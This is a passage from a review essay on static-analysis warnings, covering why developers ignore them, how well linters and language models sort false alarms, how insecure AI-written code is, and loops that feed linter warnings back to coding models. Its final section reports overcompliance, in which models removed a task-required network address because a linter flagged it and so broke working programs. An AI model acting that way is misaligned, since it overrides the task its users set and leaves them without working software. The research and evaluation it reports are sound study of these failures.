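The first reason is false alarms. One developer in the 2013 study described a long list of FindBugs warnings with no context as "a bunch of junk to sift through".

A warning may also be correct but so unclear that the developer can't tell. Another participant read a warning about "raising a string exception" and didn't know why this was bad or what to do instead. Several participants wanted links to examples or an explanation in more natural language.

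Some warnings are clear and correct but hard to act on. In JavaScript, two equals signs convert values before comparing them, so the number 1 equals the text "1", while three equals signs compare without converting. ESLint has a rule that requires three, but changing old code can break it if the programmer was relying on the conversion. One of the ESLint interviewees said it can take considerable time to work out what the programmer meant. Another thought it was risky to clean up old code just to turn on a rule and had "been bitten by that a couple of times". In a team of 60 or 70 people, a new rule can also require changes to files that colleagues are already editing.

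Quick fixes reduce this effort, but developers still have to check them. One of the 20 developers in the 2013 study had to repair automatic changes by hand, and another had used several tools whose fixes conflicted. Most of those who suggested a design for quick fixes wanted to see the new code before accepting it.

Finally, a warning can be correct and easy to fix but hardly matter. Ten of the 15 ESLint interviewees considered style the least important category of rules. However, 82% of projects that chose their own rules instead of starting from a ready-made set enabled at least one style rule, while only 52% enabled any rule from the possible-errors category. Developers probably get many warnings they consider minor. Projects that started from a ready-made set most often switched off the rule against printing messages to the console, which is a normal way to look for bugs.

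ESLint lets teams treat a broken rule as a warning or as an error, which can stop the build. Several interviewees used only errors because their colleagues ignored warnings. One explained that when warnings stay in a project for a long time, newcomers see them and conclude that it's "not my job to fix it".

Developers may also ignore a warning because they mean to deal with it later. Most participants in the 2013 study wanted to hide warnings temporarily, but their tools made this difficult. One was afraid to switch a rule off in case he forgot to switch it back on. Another wanted to record that a warning was harmless for now but would matter under certain conditions.

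### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

For *Case Study on Data-driven Deployment of Program Analysis* (2021), Ljungberg, Åkerman and colleagues interviewed three senior engineers at a company with more than 3,000 employees. The engineers described the decision to use static analysis as a trade-off between costs and benefits, and one said that other ways of reducing defects, such as testing, were sometimes more efficient.

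A developer can apply the same reasoning to a single warning. Let c be the cost of checking whether the warning is real, p the chance that it is, f the cost of fixing the problem and H the harm that a fix would avoid. Checking is worthwhile if

p × (H − f) > c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking a warning takes 10 minutes, fixing a real problem takes another 10, and leaving it unfixed leads to 50 minutes of work on average. Fixing a real problem then saves 40 minutes. If the rule has a precision of 64%, checking a warning saves 25.6 minutes on average, well above the 10 minutes it takes. At 28% it saves 11.2 minutes, which is barely worthwhile, and at 10% it saves only 4. Checking is worthwhile only when precision is above 25%, which is c divided by H − f.

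The other reasons for ignoring warnings move this break-even point:

| Situation | Check | Fix | Harm avoided | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 min | 10 min | 50 min | 25% |
| Unclear message | 30 min | 10 min | 50 min | 75% |
| Costly fix | 10 min | 30 min | 50 min | 50% |
| Minor problem | 10 min | 10 min | 15 min | None |
| Serious problem | 10 min | 10 min | 1,010 min | 1% |

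Checking a warning about the minor problem isn't worthwhile even if the linter is always right, because catching a real problem saves only five minutes. The serious problem is worth checking for even if 98 of every 100 warnings are false.

This is a reason to doubt any single limit on bad warnings, such as Google's 10%. Ljungberg and colleagues' system switched off a type of warning if users marked more than 5% of its comments as not useful. Such limits are easy to apply and help preserve trust, but they apply the same standard to a rule about spacing as to a rule about leaked passwords.

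In practice, developers don't know these numbers and have to guess from experience, which can mislead them. With a precision of 28%, about one developer in five would find that their first five warnings were all false (0.72⁵ ≈ 19%). They might reasonably conclude that the rule is useless, even though its warnings are barely worth checking in the original example.

The calculation also depends on whose harm is counted. The developer spends the ten minutes addressing a security warning, but if the app leaks its users' data, the users suffer much of the harm. Ignoring the warning can therefore make sense for the developer and still be a bad decision overall.

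### A security linter on unfamiliar code

A linter's precision can fall sharply on code that its makers didn't test it on. The Puppet linter described earlier went from a reported precision of 99% to 28% when project owners judged its warnings.

Many of the linter's mistakes came from matching text without regard to its purpose. It reported weak encryption when a script stored a checksum, a value used to verify a file, because the variable's name contained `md5`. It flagged part of a condition as a secret because the line contained the word "key". It also flagged usernames as secrets, and these made up 48% of the secrets it reported. One project owner pointed out that the flagged account names were in Puppet's public documentation.

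Reis and colleagues used such feedback to write a new linter. The first version looked for secrets only where a script assigned a piece of text to a variable or setting, and it ignored values known to be harmless. On one of the samples that the researchers had judged themselves, these changes removed 45 of the 91 false alarms but also 12 of the 159 correct warnings, raising precision from 64% to 76%.

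Later versions let teams list the http addresses they considered safe and turn off the username check on its own. The team also removed words such as "todo" from the rule about suspicious comments because developers found those warnings noisy.

The team tested the new linter by asking 131 people with relevant experience to judge three warnings each. Fourteen participants came from online Puppet communities and the rest from Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Based on their judgments, the final version's precision was 83%.

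Reis and colleagues present this as an increase from 28% to 83%, but the first figure comes from owners judging warnings about their own projects, and the second comes mostly from outsiders looking at a short piece of someone else's code. Owners accepted one of 73 warnings about http, while outsiders accepted 32 of 35 such warnings from the new linter. The list of safe addresses may explain part of this difference, but outsiders also could not tell whether a connection carried anything sensitive.

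A fairer comparison uses only the outsiders' judgements, which put precision at 76% for the first version and 83% for the last. These figures also exclude "I'm not sure" answers. Counting those against the linter would lower its final precision to 74%.

The feedback helped remove some silly mistakes, but it couldn't give the linter information about how people use the software. When the team reported the new linter's warnings to the owners of active projects, two owners replied that the problems didn't matter because their software wasn't in production.

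### Predicting which warnings matter

Another approach keeps the rules unchanged and trains a program to predict which warnings developers will act on. The program learns from old warnings, using measures such as how often a file has changed and how developers handled its other warnings. Several studies used a set of these measures known as the "golden features" and reported almost perfect predictions.

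Kang, Aw and Lo found in *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools* (2022) that the results were inflated. Some of the clues contained the answers, a mistake called data leakage. One kind of clue was the share of warnings in a particular part of the code that developers had acted on, and the calculation included the warnings that the program was supposed to predict. If a file has only one warning, that share is either 0% or 100%, which reveals whether developers acted on it. Many of the warnings in the test data were also in the training data, so the program could reuse the answers from training.

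The studies' labels were also unreliable. A warning was labelled as worth acting on if it had disappeared from a later version of the project. But developers often delete flagged code for unrelated reasons, as they did with nearly all the leaking inner classes that Habchi and colleagues examined. Kang and colleagues found that the labels depended on which later version was used and often differed from people's judgements.

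### Language models as judges

A language model can read the flagged code and the warning, so it doesn't need a history of what developers fixed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) reviews several earlier systems of this kind, some of which scored very well on public tests.

One of these, LLM4FPM, had an F1 score of 0.99 on Juliet, a collection of artificial test programs. F1 combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. However, about 85% of the warnings in that test were correct, so a program that accepted every warning would have scored 0.92. On real projects, the system recognised 37 of 43 confirmed false alarms. That sample contained no confirmed real problems, so it doesn't measure how many real problems the system would have hidden.

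Deshapriya and colleagues ran PMD and another analyser, SonarQube, on short Java examples from the programming site Stack Overflow and on the Java code of Apache Tomcat, a widely used web server. They judged a sample of the warnings by hand against published coding standards, then kept only the warnings from rules that had produced at least one false alarm.

The researchers gave three language models the relevant lines of code, the warning and a description of the rule, edited to match the standards. The table shows how often each model agreed with the researchers. The "best constant guess" is the score for giving every warning that sample's more common answer.

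| Sample | False alarms | Best constant guess | OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMD, Stack Overflow | 71% | 71% | 95% | 89% | 95% |
| PMD, Tomcat | 62% | 62% | 61% | 68% | 63% |
| SonarQube, Stack Overflow | 20% | 80% | 89% | 89% | 88% |
| SonarQube, Tomcat | 15% | 85% | 83% | 89% | 91% |

The models were very good at spotting false alarms on the first sample, but barely better than always guessing the same answer on the second. The best model's F1 score for this task ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 across the four samples.

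Much of the variation comes from which rules produced the warnings. In the first sample, 105 of the 139 warnings were about missing comments. The models usually judged these correctly because the edited description explained which parts of a program needed a comment. In the second sample, 45 of the 117 warnings came from the Law of Demeter, a rule that discourages code from reaching through one object to use another. The models judged only 21 to 26 of these correctly, about as many as random guessing would.

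Deshapriya and colleagues then tried two more elaborate methods on the two rules that had caused the most mistakes. In the first, called debating, one copy of the model argued that the warning was real, another argued that it was false, a third criticised the arguments and a fourth decided. In the second, called self-consistency, the model answered five times and the researchers used the most common answer.

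| Model | Single answer | Debating | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 59% | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 61% |
| o4-mini | 54% | 60% | 58% |

Debating made Gemini significantly worse, and o4-mini's improvement could easily be due to chance. With o4-mini, the extra answers raised the cost of judging a warning from about $0.01 to $0.04 or $0.05. The models only argued about the same few lines and couldn't search the project for more information as a coding agent can, although the study calls these methods "agentic".

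The results probably understate what language models can now do, because the researchers chose the three models from a ranking they consulted in October 2025. Even with better models, teams would still disagree about what counts as a false alarm. For example, a missing comment is a fault under one coding standard and acceptable under another, so a model can't reliably classify that warning unless someone specifies the standard.

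Older and much smaller machine learning programs often did better than the language models on the same data, but they had trained on other warnings from the same samples, while the language models had to rely on the instructions.

Switching off a few rules may be simpler than any of these methods. In the full sample of PMD warnings on Stack Overflow code, all 98 false alarms came from 13 of the 188 rules. Switching off those 13 rules would have removed every false alarm in that sample, but also 41 correct warnings out of 433.

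## People who are warned about code they did not write

Most of the developers in the studies so far got warnings about code that they or their colleagues had written. Someone who uses a coding agent may get a warning about a line that no person has read. This matters because recent tests show that AI models don't reliably write secure code.

### How often AI-written code is insecure

Some studies count code as insecure if a static analyser raises a warning about it. That measure can't be used to judge linters, because the analyser's own mistakes affect the result. The alternative is a security oracle, a test of security that doesn't depend on the linter, such as a working attack.

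*BaxBench* (2025) tests the security of AI-written code by attacking it. A model writes the server side of 28 web applications, each in 14 programming setups. Ordinary tests check that each program works, and then the benchmark runs attacks that security experts prepared. A program counts as insecure if any attack succeeds.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) reports that, in the benchmark's public results as of October 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote working programs for 86% of the tasks and programs that also withstood every attack for 56%. About 35% of its working programs were insecure. Farinha also ran a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, on the 28 applications in two of the setups. It wrote 16 working and secure programs (57%) in one and 18 (64%) in the other, but the test is too small to tell whether the newer model is better.

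A program that withstands these attacks may still be insecure, because BaxBench runs only one to four security tests on each application. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had AI models write new attacks for the same 28 applications. The new attacks exposed more than twice as many insecure programs. The researchers checked all 71 attacks by hand and found only one that was unsound. They used the same method to create AutoBaxBench, a set of 40 new applications, most of them somewhat harder. The best model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote working and secure programs for 36% of these tasks.

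Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested six newer models as coding agents. Their benchmark, LSCBench, starts from 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the vulnerable code from each project and asked the agent to write it again, as a single function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the program should do without mentioning security. The researchers then used a hidden test to attack the running program and check whether the agent had recreated the vulnerability.

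Claude Fable 5 did best of the six models, writing working and secure code for 25.1% of the 450 tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol came second with 24.7%, and the lowest score was 16.4%.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Model | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | Security experts | Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% | 56% |
| AutoBaxBench | AI models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83% | 36% |
| LSCBench | Known vulnerabilities | GPT-5.6-Sol | 89% | 25% |

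The LSCBench figure is not an estimate for ordinary code, because every task gives the model a chance to repeat a mistake that someone has already made. For most tasks, the researchers favoured vulnerabilities that were in large projects and took many changes to fix. Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which was tested and helped write the tasks, though it ranked in the middle. Still, all three tests show that a program can work well and be easy to attack.

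The LSCBench agents did best on memory errors, which a simple check next to the risky line can often prevent, but only 34% of those attempts both worked and were secure. For vulnerabilities that expose private information, the figure was under 1%. Preventing those requires deciding who may see which data, which the instructions didn't specify and a linter usually can't determine from the code. Warnings would therefore help with only some of the mistakes agents make.

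A linter could catch some other failures more easily. One task was to rebuild a feature that imports data from an uploaded archive of files in YAML, a text format. Kimi K3 read the files with `new Yaml().load(text)`, which allows an attacker to upload a file that controls what kinds of object the program creates. The agent wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug involving corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 ordinary tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safe setting of the same parser. A linter rule that matches the unsafe call could have caught Kimi K3's mistake.

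### Experiments with AI assistants

These tests measure what a model writes when nobody intervenes. A person might correct the code before using it, or introduce new mistakes.

Two experiments from 2023 reached different conclusions about whether AI assistants make code less secure. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related tasks, such as encrypting text and querying a database. Those who had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex wrote less secure code than those who didn't, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues asked 58 students to write a shopping list program in C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make. Students with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one.

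The difference in tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Encryption involves choices that a programmer may not know exist, so a bad suggestion is hard to recognise. The shopping list mostly required careful handling of memory, and students can easily make memory errors without AI help. Both experiments used models that are long out of date, so neither is strong evidence of the quality of today's suggestions.

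*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) gives some support to the finding about misplaced confidence. In its experiment, 44 professional developers did security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant. Copilot helped them write working code, but nobody wrote a fully secure solution with or without it, so Copilot can't be the only cause of the insecure code. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, but only a few explicitly considered it when using Copilot, and many didn't realise that their finished code was insecure.

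### How much of the code people read

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running commands or reading files, without looking closely. A command can delete data without leaving any trace in the finished code, so a linter that checks only the code can't warn about it.

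The survey relies on self-reported habits, and its sample wasn't representative. The researchers also discarded more than half of the responses, mostly because people had finished too quickly. One excluded participant had apparently used an AI model, since an answer began "A strong survey response would be:".

On sites such as GitHub, developers and agents propose changes as pull requests, which someone can review before merging them into the project. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) both summarise studies of project records, which found that many pull requests from agents get no human review. When people do take part, they often steer the agent instead of inspecting its code independently.

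In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and Zou (2026) report a result that seems to point the other way. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Both findings can be true, because the count includes only code that someone chose to discuss. A project might discuss a few of its agents' changes at length and merge the rest unread.

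A quick merge doesn't prove that nobody read the change, either. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects often merged agents' pull requests without further changes, but they treated human pull requests much the same way. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026), a study of changes to build files, found that reviewers often replied with just "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). A reviewer could write that after reading the change carefully or without reading it at all.

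Much of this research also uses one collection of pull requests, AIDev. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that studies of AIDev have reached opposite conclusions about how often projects accept agents' changes and how much effort the reviews take. The results depend on which agents and projects the researchers include. Some AI-written code enters projects without human review, but any single percentage would be misleading.

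There is less evidence about people with no programming training. They can use agents through vibe coding, which means describing the software they want and leaving the code to the agent. Wu, Ge and colleagues cite a review that found beginners to be the most enthusiastic users of vibe coding. They also write that vibe coders check whether the program works but rarely inspect the code. Someone who can't read code has few other ways to check it. In LSCBench, checking only whether the program worked would have missed most of the vulnerabilities.

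### The feedback loop without an author

Suppose someone asks an agent for the archive import feature and gets Kimi's version, and a linter marks the call to `load`.

A person who gives instructions in a chat window and then tries out the finished program may never open the file and see the linter's warning. A review comment is more likely to reach them, but Zhong and colleagues found that 85–87% of the reviews started by AI agents ended after the first comment. Some people may have fixed the problem without replying, so this doesn't show that they ignored the comment.

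A person who notices the warning then has to understand it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand code that an agent has written for them in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. A randomly chosen group had an agent that edited the code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about their own program.

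The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a gap conventionally considered large. Those who pasted in the task description or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less, although students who cared less about the task may have been more likely to take these shortcuts. Beginners with an agent produced code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it.

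This result probably exaggerates how hard it is to understand a warning. Half of the questions tested memory, such as which functions the program contained. People remember code better if they typed it, but someone reading a warning can look at the code. The remaining questions asked what a piece of code was for, or how the page would change if the code changed. Predicting the effect of a change is the closest of these to judging a fix, and it was the only type of question on which agent users didn't do clearly worse. None of the questions were about security.

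The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their own programs, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did slightly better on average because they started with better programs. After accounting for that head start, they did worse than the chatbot users. This suggests that people find it harder to change code an agent wrote, but repairing a vulnerability can require different knowledge from adding a button. To fix the archive import, for example, the person would have to know whether any legitimate file relies on the unsafe setting.

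Learning is the most doubtful step. A developer who typed the unsafe call might remember the warning and choose the safe setting next time, but someone who uses an agent won't be typing the call next time. It would be more useful for them to learn to ask for safe handling of uploaded files, or to check for it, and a warning about one line of Java may not teach that. Balepur and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people learned new skills less well when they used agents, but those studies didn't examine what people learn from warnings.

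| Step | Evidence when an AI model wrote the code |
|---|---|
| The rule fires | Follows from how linters work |
| The person notices the warning | Inferred from how people review AI-written code |
| The person understands it | Partly measured: students understood agent-written code less well, but saw no warnings |
| The person changes the code | Partly measured: students found it harder to extend such code, but had no vulnerability to fix |
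| The person avoids the problem next time | Inferred |

### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

Code reviewers usually read code they didn't write, so older research on code review is useful here. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java that handled user registration. The researchers had written the code and planted two vulnerabilities in it. When a database error occurred, the program copied sensitive account details into a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

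One group received no special instructions. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security, and two of these also had to work through a checklist. The longer checklist had 22 questions, while the shorter one had seven, all relevant to the code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log problem | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
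| The same, with the long checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with the short checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% for MD5 with the short checklist, but its counts, 28 of 41, give 68%.)

Braz and colleagues write that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. Averaged over the two vulnerabilities, the detection rate rose from 12% to 54%, between four and five times as high, which is still a big improvement from a simple request. Neither checklist made a statistically significant further difference, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

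Many reviewers in the first group were thinking about other things, such as the structure of the code. The request solved that attention problem, but not a lack of knowledge. One reviewer who had a checklist still missed the use of MD5, explaining, "I estimated during the review that it was a good choice".

Linter warnings could still be useful despite the result for checklists. A checklist prompts reviewers to check whether the code uses a weak method somewhere, whereas a linter can flag the line containing MD5 and explain what is wrong with it. That might have helped the reviewers who didn't know MD5 was weak. The log problem would be harder to catch with a simple rule, because the rule would have to recognise that the logged text contained private information.

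A general request may also lose its effect, as warnings can, if people see it in every review. The participants got it only once, from researchers.

### Explaining risky code in the editor

Another approach is to flag sensitive code before anyone has found a fault in it. *From Detection to Prevention* (Krishnamurthy, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype plug-in for IntelliJ IDEA, an editor widely used for Java. The plug-in rates each method (a named block of code) by how much a mistake in it could harm security. When the developer hovers over an icon, the plug-in shows a language model's explanation of the danger and suggested precautions.

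The plug-in has to rate methods quickly, so it uses simple measurements of the code instead of analysing what the code does. The user can choose the number of lines, the number of paths through the method, or a measure of how poorly the parts of the code fit together. The plug-in ranks the methods by the chosen measurement and divides them into High, Medium and Low.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried this on a deliberately vulnerable Java application with 99 methods, eight of which earlier research had identified as vulnerable. Length worked best and put all eight in the High or Medium group, but those groups contained 90 of the 99 methods. Choosing 90 methods at random would include all eight about 45% of the time.

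The High group alone is more informative, because its 35 methods included seven of the eight vulnerable ones, where chance would give about three. A High rating used as a warning would have 88% recall and 20% precision. But long methods have more room for mistakes of every kind, so this doesn't show that length identifies code that matters for security. Counting paths put only three of the eight vulnerable methods in the High or Medium group, and the third measurement put only one there.

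The explanations have a related problem, because the plug-in prompts the language model to explain why a method is security-critical, not to decide whether it is. A long but harmless method will therefore get a plausible explanation of why it is dangerous. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that the advice in such cases was reasonable but more generic. GPT-5's explanations took about seven seconds per method and were more specific than those of the faster GPT-4 model, but they still often failed to point to the relevant line.

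An explanation of what a method does and what could go wrong might help someone who didn't write the code more than a short linter message would. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest using their approach to make AI-written code safer, but they haven't yet tested the plug-in with users.

None of the experiments described here compared people who got security warnings about AI-written code with people who didn't. FixDroid's design would suit such a trial. Participants could all build the same feature with a coding agent, and a randomly chosen half could also get linter warnings. The researchers could then attack the finished programs. They would also need to record whether each participant opened the flagged file, and whether the participant fixed the code or passed the warning back to the agent.

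## Giving the warning to the model while it writes

A program can pass a linter's warning straight to the model that wrote the flagged code, so nobody has to notice the warning first. Researchers have tried this in two ways. In the first, the linter checks the finished program and the model rewrites it, and these steps repeat until the warnings are gone. In the second, the linter runs while the model is still writing, and the model has to redo the flagged part immediately.

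### Checking a finished program in rounds

Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?*, introduced a method called Feedback-Driven Security Patching (FDSP), which uses the Python linter Bandit. It has four steps:

1. A model writes a Python function from a description.
2. Bandit checks the function and reports the line and type of any problem.
3. The model reads the report and proposes several possible fixes.
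4. The model rewrites the function using one of these proposals, and Bandit checks the result. This step repeats until Bandit finds nothing or the attempts run out.

The team tried FDSP on 470 tasks based on questions from Stack Overflow. The method keeps rewriting code until Bandit flags nothing, so a good final Bandit score is almost guaranteed. Results from CodeQL, a deeper analyser from GitHub that was not used in the rewriting, are more informative. The table shows the share of GPT-4's functions that each tool flagged.

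| | Flagged by Bandit | Flagged by CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 40.2% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4 looks for security problems itself | 25.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 gets Bandit's report | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| Full FDSP | 7.4% | 7.7% |

Bandit's counts show that giving GPT-4 the report works far better than asking it to check its own code, but CodeQL's counts show a difference of half a percentage point. Alrashedy and colleagues didn't test whether the rewritten functions still worked, because the functions depended on databases and other outside services.

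Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, did test whether the programs worked. They gave GPT-4o the same 470 tasks, then up to ten rounds of warnings from Bandit and Pylint, a linter that mostly checks style and likely errors. The share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from over 40% to about 14%, and the share that passed their tests rose from about 37% to 47%. About 5% of rounds added security warnings.

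One rewrite that Blyth and colleagues present as a successful repair removes a linter warning but breaks the program. GPT-4o had written a function that counts the rows in a database table by pasting the table's name into the query. Bandit warned of SQL injection, so GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder. That is normally the right fix, but databases accept placeholders only for values, not for table names, so the new query always fails.

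*PromSec* (Nazzal and Khreishah, 2024) keeps the linter's warnings from the language model. A separate neural network alters a graph of the program's structure to remove the weaknesses. The language model then works out what prompt could have produced the altered code and writes a new program from that prompt. The linter is used only to count the remaining problems and determine when to stop. To check that programs still did their job, the researchers mostly measured how similar the graphs were before and after. They ran only 20 programs on random inputs to compare their behaviour, and all 20 gave the same results as before.

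### Interrupting the model

In all three methods, the model gets a chance to finish its mistake and build on it. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, step in earlier. They use Semgrep, a fast linter whose rules look like fragments of the code they match. Their main method, Steering, works like this:

1. Each time the model completes a line, a control program runs Semgrep on the code so far, provided that the unfinished code is grammatically valid.
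2. If Semgrep raises a warning, the control program stops the model and deletes the flagged line and everything after it.
3. It adds the warning to the end of the user's prompt, along with a recommended alternative. The prompt says to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.
4. The model continues from the last line that remains.
5. If the same warning comes back, the control program deletes all the code and the model starts again.

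The fifth step deals with mistakes that begin early in the program. A model that has imported an unsafe library tends to use it, and deleting one later line doesn't change that. The prompt holds at most two warnings at a time. After five rollbacks, the model finishes the program without the linter.

The second method, Comment, puts the warning in the code and leaves the prompt unchanged. The model has to write a comment before each block of code explaining what the block will do. When Semgrep raises a warning, the control program deletes the code back to the last of these comments. It then inserts a new comment that begins "I will avoid this issue:" and gives Semgrep's message. The model continues as though it had written the comment itself.

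### Three tests of security

Lunghi and colleagues compared these methods with FDSP, PromSec and Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own program without a linter. They used three models with public weights: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the newer and much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. All tasks were in Python, and each benchmark had its own security oracle.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Security oracle | Linter warnings |
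|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | 73 | A language model judges the code | Very common, by design |
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | Security tests | Rare |
| BaxBench | 84 | Attacks on the running program | The most common one contradicts the task |

RiskyPy has the weakest oracle, which is GPT-5.1 acting as a judge. To check it, two experienced engineers labelled 50 programs as secure or insecure. They agreed on only 33, and one was much stricter than the other. GPT-5.1 agreed with them on 28 of those 33. That agreement is reasonable, but RiskyPy is also the only benchmark on which any method produced a statistically significant gain.

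### What the warnings achieved

The table shows DeepSeek's results on RiskyPy, averaged over three runs. The last column compares the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model produces) with the number in an unguided attempt.

| Method | Works | Secure | Works and is secure | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 1.0× |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 1.7× |
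| Comment | 81.3% | 60.3% | 45.7% | 1.9× |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 9.8× |
| Self-Refine (no linter) | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 18.3× |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 59.4% | 44.7% | 24.1× |

Steering raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by 12 percentage points, but it also broke programs. Whether the gain is worth the broken programs depends on whether someone tests the code and discards failures. If they do, a broken program wastes some time, while an insecure one may go unnoticed. Among the programs that worked, 78% were secure with Steering, compared with 55% without guidance.

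Self-Refine did almost as well without a linter, at 63.5% to 64.4%, a difference of two programs out of 219. DeepSeek could apparently find most of these problems when it reviewed its own code, so the linter mainly saved tokens. It saved less time, because Semgrep has to run after every line and each interruption means a new request to the model. Steering took nearly ten times as long as an unguided attempt, compared with eight times for FDSP and 18 times for Self-Refine. An unguided attempt took only two seconds, though, so a wait of about 20 seconds may not matter much.

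Comment didn't help at all, but Steering did. Comment gives the model only Semgrep's message, while Steering adds a recommendation for each rule, which Lunghi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write beforehand. Part of Steering's gain may therefore come from a stronger model's advice on how to fix the problem. The methods also differ in where they put the warning and how far they roll back the code, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

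There was also no group whose prompt just asked for secure code. A simple request like that made the human reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiment much better at finding vulnerabilities, and adding one here would take almost no effort.

The gain on RiskyPy didn't carry over to the other models or benchmarks. This table shows the share of working and secure programs without guidance and with Steering.

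| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | 31.5% → 28.8% | 34.7% → 30.6% | 52.5% → 64.4% |
| SecEvalPlus | 9.3% → 6.4% | 12.9% → 14.0% | 31.4% → 34.8% |
| BaxBench | 4.8% → 3.6% | 10.3% → 10.3% | 38.9% → 28.6% |

Only two of these nine changes, DeepSeek's gain on RiskyPy and its loss on BaxBench, are statistically significant. None of the other methods significantly improved either Qwen model. PromSec did the most damage, reducing the share of the smaller Qwen model's RiskyPy programs that worked from 72.6% to 1.4%. That may be partly unfair to PromSec, because its published code didn't include the trained network and Lunghi and colleagues had to train their own.

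### How little a warning says

A warning can help only if it points to a real problem. In the three unguided runs on RiskyPy, DeepSeek wrote 211 working programs. The percentages in the paper imply these counts:

| | Insecure | Secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Semgrep or Bandit | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Total | 96 | 115 | 211 |

Among the working programs, the linters had high recall, flagging 90 of the 96 insecure ones, but they also flagged 99 of the 115 secure ones. As a result, 47.6% of the flagged programs were insecure, compared with 45.5% of all the working programs. A linter flag is therefore almost useless for judging whether one of these programs is secure.

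This is partly because the benchmark's makers kept a task only if Semgrep or Bandit flagged another model's solution to it, so nearly every program contains something that triggers a rule. A warning on ordinary code is probably more informative. But BaxBench's tasks were not selected this way, and DeepSeek's flagged programs there were still no more likely to be open to attack than its other working programs.

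SecEvalPlus has the opposite problem. Of DeepSeek's 347 working programs, 215 were insecure, and the linters flagged nine of those. They flagged at most 5.6% of the insecure programs from any of the three models. Even if a model had repaired every flagged program perfectly, more than 94% of the insecure ones would have remained insecure. Many of the weaknesses in this benchmark have no distinctive pattern that a linter rule could match.

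People's judgements also often disagree with the tools. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, reviewed 1,080 samples of AI-written code and found 61% of them secure. Semgrep rated a similar share secure, 60%, but its results matched the human judgement on only 65% of individual samples. CodeQL's matched on 61%, the same rate as labelling every sample secure.

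### Overcompliance

DeepSeek's loss on BaxBench comes mostly from a single Semgrep rule, which flags server programs that listen on the network address `0.0.0.0`. Other machines can connect to a program listening on that address, whereas only programs on the same machine can connect to one listening on `127.0.0.1`. Semgrep flags `0.0.0.0` because a developer might expose a program to the outside world by accident.

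BaxBench runs each application in a container, a sealed-off environment, and connects to it from outside, so the task description requires the address `0.0.0.0`. Across the three models, Semgrep flagged this address in 83 cases where the unguided program had worked. With Steering, the models removed the address in 79 of these cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first.

This is overcompliance, where the model follows a warning even though the task requires the flagged behaviour. A developer who ignores a false alarm leaves a working program alone, but here the share of DeepSeek's applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. FDSP also changed the address, and only 2.4% of DeepSeek's applications worked afterwards.

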